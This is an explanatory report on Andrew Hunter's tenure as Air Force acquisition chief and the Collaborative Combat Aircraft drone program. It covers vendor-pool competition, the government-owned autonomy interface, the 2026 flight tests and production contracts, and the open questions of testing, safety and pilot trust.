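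Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office by about half in May 2025, and a January 2026 strategy called for the military to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. With so few testers and so little time, the Pentagon is now more likely to field AI that nobody has tested properly, though Plummer's worry that engineers will hold systems back forever is reasonable in principle.

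## What did Hunter do and say about AI as the Air Force's chief buyer?

In his 2021 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hunter treated AI mostly as one kind of software among others. He said he would help programs across the Air Force adopt AI, machine learning, better cybersecurity and modern ways of writing code. He called for upgrades to all software in weeks and months. He also wanted "clearly identifiable units" to represent users throughout a program, and thought the service might have to support new suppliers to avoid depending on a single one.

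He was making much the same argument in September 2022, seven months into the job. He told the Air & Space Forces Association's annual conference that the acquisition process rested on industrial models from the 1960s and 1970s, which might not suit equipment that relied heavily on software. His main chance to change that process was the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the uncrewed jet that will fly alongside crewed fighters.

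### From laboratory project to program of record

The CCA grew out of Skyborg, a project of the Air Force Research Laboratory. By 2018 the laboratory was experimenting with software that could fly more than one type of uncrewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. There was no program of record to buy Skyborg.

While the laboratory worked on the software, companies spent their own money designing and flying uncrewed jets. Frank Kendall, by then secretary of the Air Force, led a review of the service's most urgent operational problems, and officials looked for technology that could quickly help with them. Hunter told the 2022 conference that officials had found a lot at AFRL that was "ready to harvest". That August, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reported that Skyborg would become a program of record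 and continue its research.

In his May 2024 statement to a Senate subcommittee, *United States Air Force Acquisition*, Hunter called Skyborg a prime example of how to get research into use as quickly as possible. It had crossed the "valley of death" that he described to senators in 2021. But Skyborg was already under way about four years before he arrived, and Goldston, in *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat*, counted six precursors to the CCA program over ten years. The main changes while Hunter was in office were in priority and money. The CCA program was to spend more in its first two years than all six precursors had spent in ten.

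People disagreed about why teaming crewed and uncrewed aircraft had taken so long. In Defense One's *Autonomous Systems Took Center Stage At AFA* (2022), Hunter said that early experiments had succeeded but were "not operationally robust capabilities to date". Mike Benitez of Shield AI, which makes autonomy software, replied in effect that the technology existed but the government hadn't paid for it. He guessed that one fighter engine cost more than all of the Pentagon's advanced autonomy programs combined. Benitez had a commercial interest in that argument, but he and Hunter could both be right, since an experiment rarely becomes a robust capability until somebody pays for years of engineering.

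### Separating the pilot from the aircraft

In a traditional program, one company builds the jet and controls how its parts and software connect. The CCA has two layers of software that can come from different companies. Flight autonomy, which comes with the airframe, keeps the aircraft stable and safe. Mission autonomy chooses tactics and tasks, so Air Force officers compare it to the pilot.

The two layers communicate through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of interfaces that the government owns. If a fighter pilot orders a CCA to search an area to the north, the mission autonomy picks a route and sends instructions, such as a new heading or altitude, in the A-GRA format. The flight software then moves the control surfaces to carry them out. Another company's mission autonomy might pick a different route, but it would send its instructions in the same format,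 so the aircraft's builder wouldn't have to rewrite anything.

Moving the software still takes some work. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting his company's program, Hivemind, to a new aircraft takes weeks. That's a supplier's estimate, but it's fairly believable because Hivemind has flown several types of drone and a version of the UH-72 helicopter.

In his 2024 statement, Hunter cited two architectures, A-GRA and AMS GRA, that the CCA program could build on. The CCA was his main example of a new way to buy weapons, but he never used the terms "artificial intelligence" or "autonomy", or otherwise told senators that the aircraft depended on them.

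He told reporters more directly that February that "the hardest part is the autonomy piece," according to TWZ's *Everything New We Just Learned About The Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. He was confident that the first version would have "useful autonomy" but expected it to be more limited than later ones.

### How continuous competition works

Hunter complained that under the usual approach, one company wins everything and then controls an aircraft for decades. In his 2024 statement, he blamed this for weak bargaining power, trouble adding new technology, disputes over data rights and a shrinking number of suppliers.

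For the CCA, the Air Force set up a pool of vendors and planned to buy the aircraft in increments, each with its own requirements. Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman worked on aircraft designs for Increment 1. The Air Force then paid Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft, but the other three companies could still compete for the production contract. By May 2024 the pool had grown to more than 20 companies, all of which were to compete for early work on Increment 2.

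Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman reportedly offered stealthier and more complicated aircraft than the two that won, and some industry officials later admitted they had misread the Air Force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA Increment 2 Requirements Left for New Air Force Leadership to Choose*. Hunter said the losing companies were able to move their design teams straight to Increment 2 of the program, and that for them this was "not a high stakes 'win or lose for 30 years'".

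The approach also deals with part of the data rights problem. Data rights are the government's legal rights to use and share technical information about what it buys. If only the builder may use the details of a jet's interfaces, the Air Force has to go back to that builder for every change and has little choice about the price. When the government owns the interfaces, it can give them to a competitor. Hunter said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force’s outgoing acquisition chief on NGAS, CCA and his biggest regrets* that dealing directly with the companies that make sensors and other mission systems also let the government see where its money was going and how fast the technology was improving.

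But owning an interface doesn't give the Air Force the code on either side of it. If the company behind a mission autonomy program went out of business, the Air Force could replace the program but might not be able to repair it. Replacing it would require another program that is nearly as good, which means paying more than one company to do similar work for years.

Hunter inherited this approach. At a March 2023 symposium, he gave "full credit" to program executives and his predecessor, and admitted that he hadn't known about the Air Force's work on vendor pools when he took the job, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He used the approach on a much more prominent program, argued for it in Congress, and planned to use a vendor pool for a new refueling aircraft. He had wanted newcomers from the start, and described a "heavy focus" on non-traditional companies in the CCA competition,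 according to George Mason University (2023).

### What he said about risk, and what he left undecided

Hunter distinguished two kinds of risk at the 2023 symposium. Acquisition risk is the chance that a program runs late, costs too much or fails. Operational risk is the chance that forces have to fight without something they need. A very ambitious first CCA might have done more in combat, but it would have been more likely to arrive late or not at all. He thought a modest first version would help pilots soon without much acquisition risk, and later increments could add to it. He had made the same point in 2022, when he warned against betting on three miracles in one program and suggested picking one.

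This is a sensible way to handle immature autonomy, provided the modest version is useful enough to justify buying. It also requires funding for the next version to arrive on time, which didn't happen for Increment 2. CSIS's *Managing Risk While Achieving Innovation* (2024) announced a discussion with Hunter on December 10 about the lessons of the CCA. There, he said Congress hadn't passed a 2025 defense budget with the funds to begin the next phase. The Air Force also hadn't decided whether the second aircraft should be cheaper or more capable than the first, so Hunter left that choice to the incoming Trump administration.

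In his January 2025 exit interview with Breaking Defense, Hunter asked whether the Defense Department could adopt "the new thing" and answered yes, citing the CCA as proof. Neither of the two autonomy programs then competing would fly on a CCA until about a year later. When he spoke, the department had adopted a new way of buying and put a lot of money behind it, but whether it could adopt the AI itself was still an open question.

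### The flights and contracts of 2026

The Air Force paid five companies to work on mission autonomy and paired software from two of them with aircraft for flight tests. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A in early February 2026, and Hivemind flew Anduril's YFQ-44A later that month.

On February 24 the YFQ-44A switched in midair from one mission autonomy program, Hivemind, to another, Anduril's own Lattice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The flight is good evidence that the interface works, because two companies' programs controlled the same jet within minutes of each other. It is only modest evidence for continuous competition, because the Air Force never confirmed that Anduril was one of the five companies it was paying for autonomy, and Anduril hinted that it had developed Lattice with its own money.

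In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril. It also awarded separate autonomy contracts to six companies and plans to choose a primary provider by summer 2027, according to Smith's *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts* (2026). Novelly's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026) also reports six, but Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) mentions only three other firms.

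Hunter's successors made these awards, but they kept to his timetable. In 2024 he had told senators to expect a production decision in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September 2026. The plan for about 1,000 aircraft also dates from his time, although Kendall announced it. Kendall estimated that each aircraft would cost $25–30 million, which would bring the whole fleet to $25–30 billion. The Air Force has asked for close to $1 billion to start buying.

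Both production contracts went to the companies that had already been paid to build test aircraft, so competition hasn't yet changed who makes the CCA. It may have more effect on later aircraft. In December 2025 the Air Force officially designated a new aircraft from Northrop Grumman, one of the companies that had lost in 2024, as the YFQ-48A. The choice of a primary autonomy provider will be a harder test of competition, because once pilots have spent years learning how one program behaves, switching to another will take much more than the few weeks needed to connect it.

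### Does replaceable software mean safe software?

An open architecture makes software easy to replace, but it doesn't show that any of the software is safe. A program can send correctly formatted instructions that take a CCA across the path of the fighter it is supposed to protect. The flight on February 24 didn't show that the software is safe either. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programs, said Sidekick and Hivemind had "performed as expected", but these were early flights. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use the CCA, compared them to a student pilot's first lessons, such as staying in the assigned airspace and avoiding other aircraft.

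The architecture helps with safety in some ways. Changing the mission autonomy doesn't change the flight software, so engineers shouldn't have to prove again that the jet can fly. David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft business, told the 2024 symposium that a company that repeated the whole airworthiness process for every new capability would fail. He had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but Hunter also wanted certification to keep up with the programmers. Testers can also compare two programs fairly by giving them the same tasks in the same aircraft, as Anduril reported doing with Hivemind and Lattice. And if one program proves dangerous, the Air Force can stop using it without grounding the fleet.

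But competition adds to the testing. With six autonomy programs and two aircraft, there are 12 combinations. If each needs about 3,000 trials to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, testing one version of every program in both aircraft would take

$$6 \times 2 \times 3{,}000 = 36{,}000$$

trials. If each company released a new version every month, that would come to 432,000 a year. These figures are only an illustration, and nearly all the trials would have to be simulated. The Air Force knew years ago that it would need a lot of simulation. AFRL's account of a weeklong summit on autonomy quotes an official, Parsons, who wanted "tens of thousands of simulation runs" for every planned flight and said demand for simulation exceeded supply. Choosing one primary provider would cut the 36,000 trials to 6,000, but it would also bring back some of the dependence on one company that Hunter wanted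 to avoid.

The software also needs checking after delivery. *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (Shanahan, 2025) calls for one framework to cover autonomous systems from development through operational use. From the supplier's side, Benitez similarly said in The Strategist's *New USAF focuses* that a standard also needs governance, with "continuous involvement".

The program's managers seem willing to accept more risk than usual. In their 2026 briefing slides, the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, they list "risk tolerant flight test" among the program's practices and add that "schedule is sacred". They also write that experiments "continued despite mishap!" but don't explain what happened. Some extra risk is reasonable when nobody is on board, but it is harder to defend when the aircraft carries weapons or flies close to a crewed one.

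### Do airmen trust it?

In September 2022 Hunter said that "strong leadership support" was needed to overcome cultural barriers. Shephard Media quoted him in *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft*, an article about fighter pilots' doubts. The remark isn't in the transcript of his conference panel that month, where he asked for top-down leadership on a different problem, connecting the Air Force's command systems. He may well have made it when he talked to reporters that week about crewed and uncrewed teaming.

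The Air Force's history with drones supported his view. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* called the service a "stubborn laggard" in adopting remotely piloted drones and blamed the pilot-centered culture of its leaders. The big increase in CCA funding in 2024 suggests that the leaders had changed their minds, but it is much weaker evidence about the views of the pilots who will have to fly with the aircraft.

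The evidence about those pilots so far is mostly about plans, and it does not show how often they would rely on a CCA in a fight or whether they would be right to do so. In 2026 the Air Force was preparing to give CCAs to Jensen's experimental unit before the software was finished, so that airmen could find its limits and developers could fix problems quickly. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, then the military deputy to Hunter's successor, said people had to be able to "intuitively assess the inputs and the outputs".

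Jensen also wants pilots to be able to ask a large language model after a flight why the CCA did what it did. This could be useful, but unless the model has access to the real causes of a decision, it may produce a convincing explanation that is wrong. Pilots would then trust the aircraft more without having any better reason to.

The Air Force's 2026 slides still include the question "Can our Culture Adapt?" and list separate training systems and restrictive guidance among the obstacles. Hunter's plans may cause some difficulty with training. At CSIS he said that CCAs wouldn't need to fly routinely for training, because the crew is a computer, and he expected this to make them cheaper to maintain. But the human pilots need practice. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, wanted them to get "sets and reps" with the aircraft as its software changed. Simulators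 can provide some of that practice, as Benitez suggested in 2022, but the Air Force will probably have to spend part of the savings on flying CCAs so that pilots can train with them.
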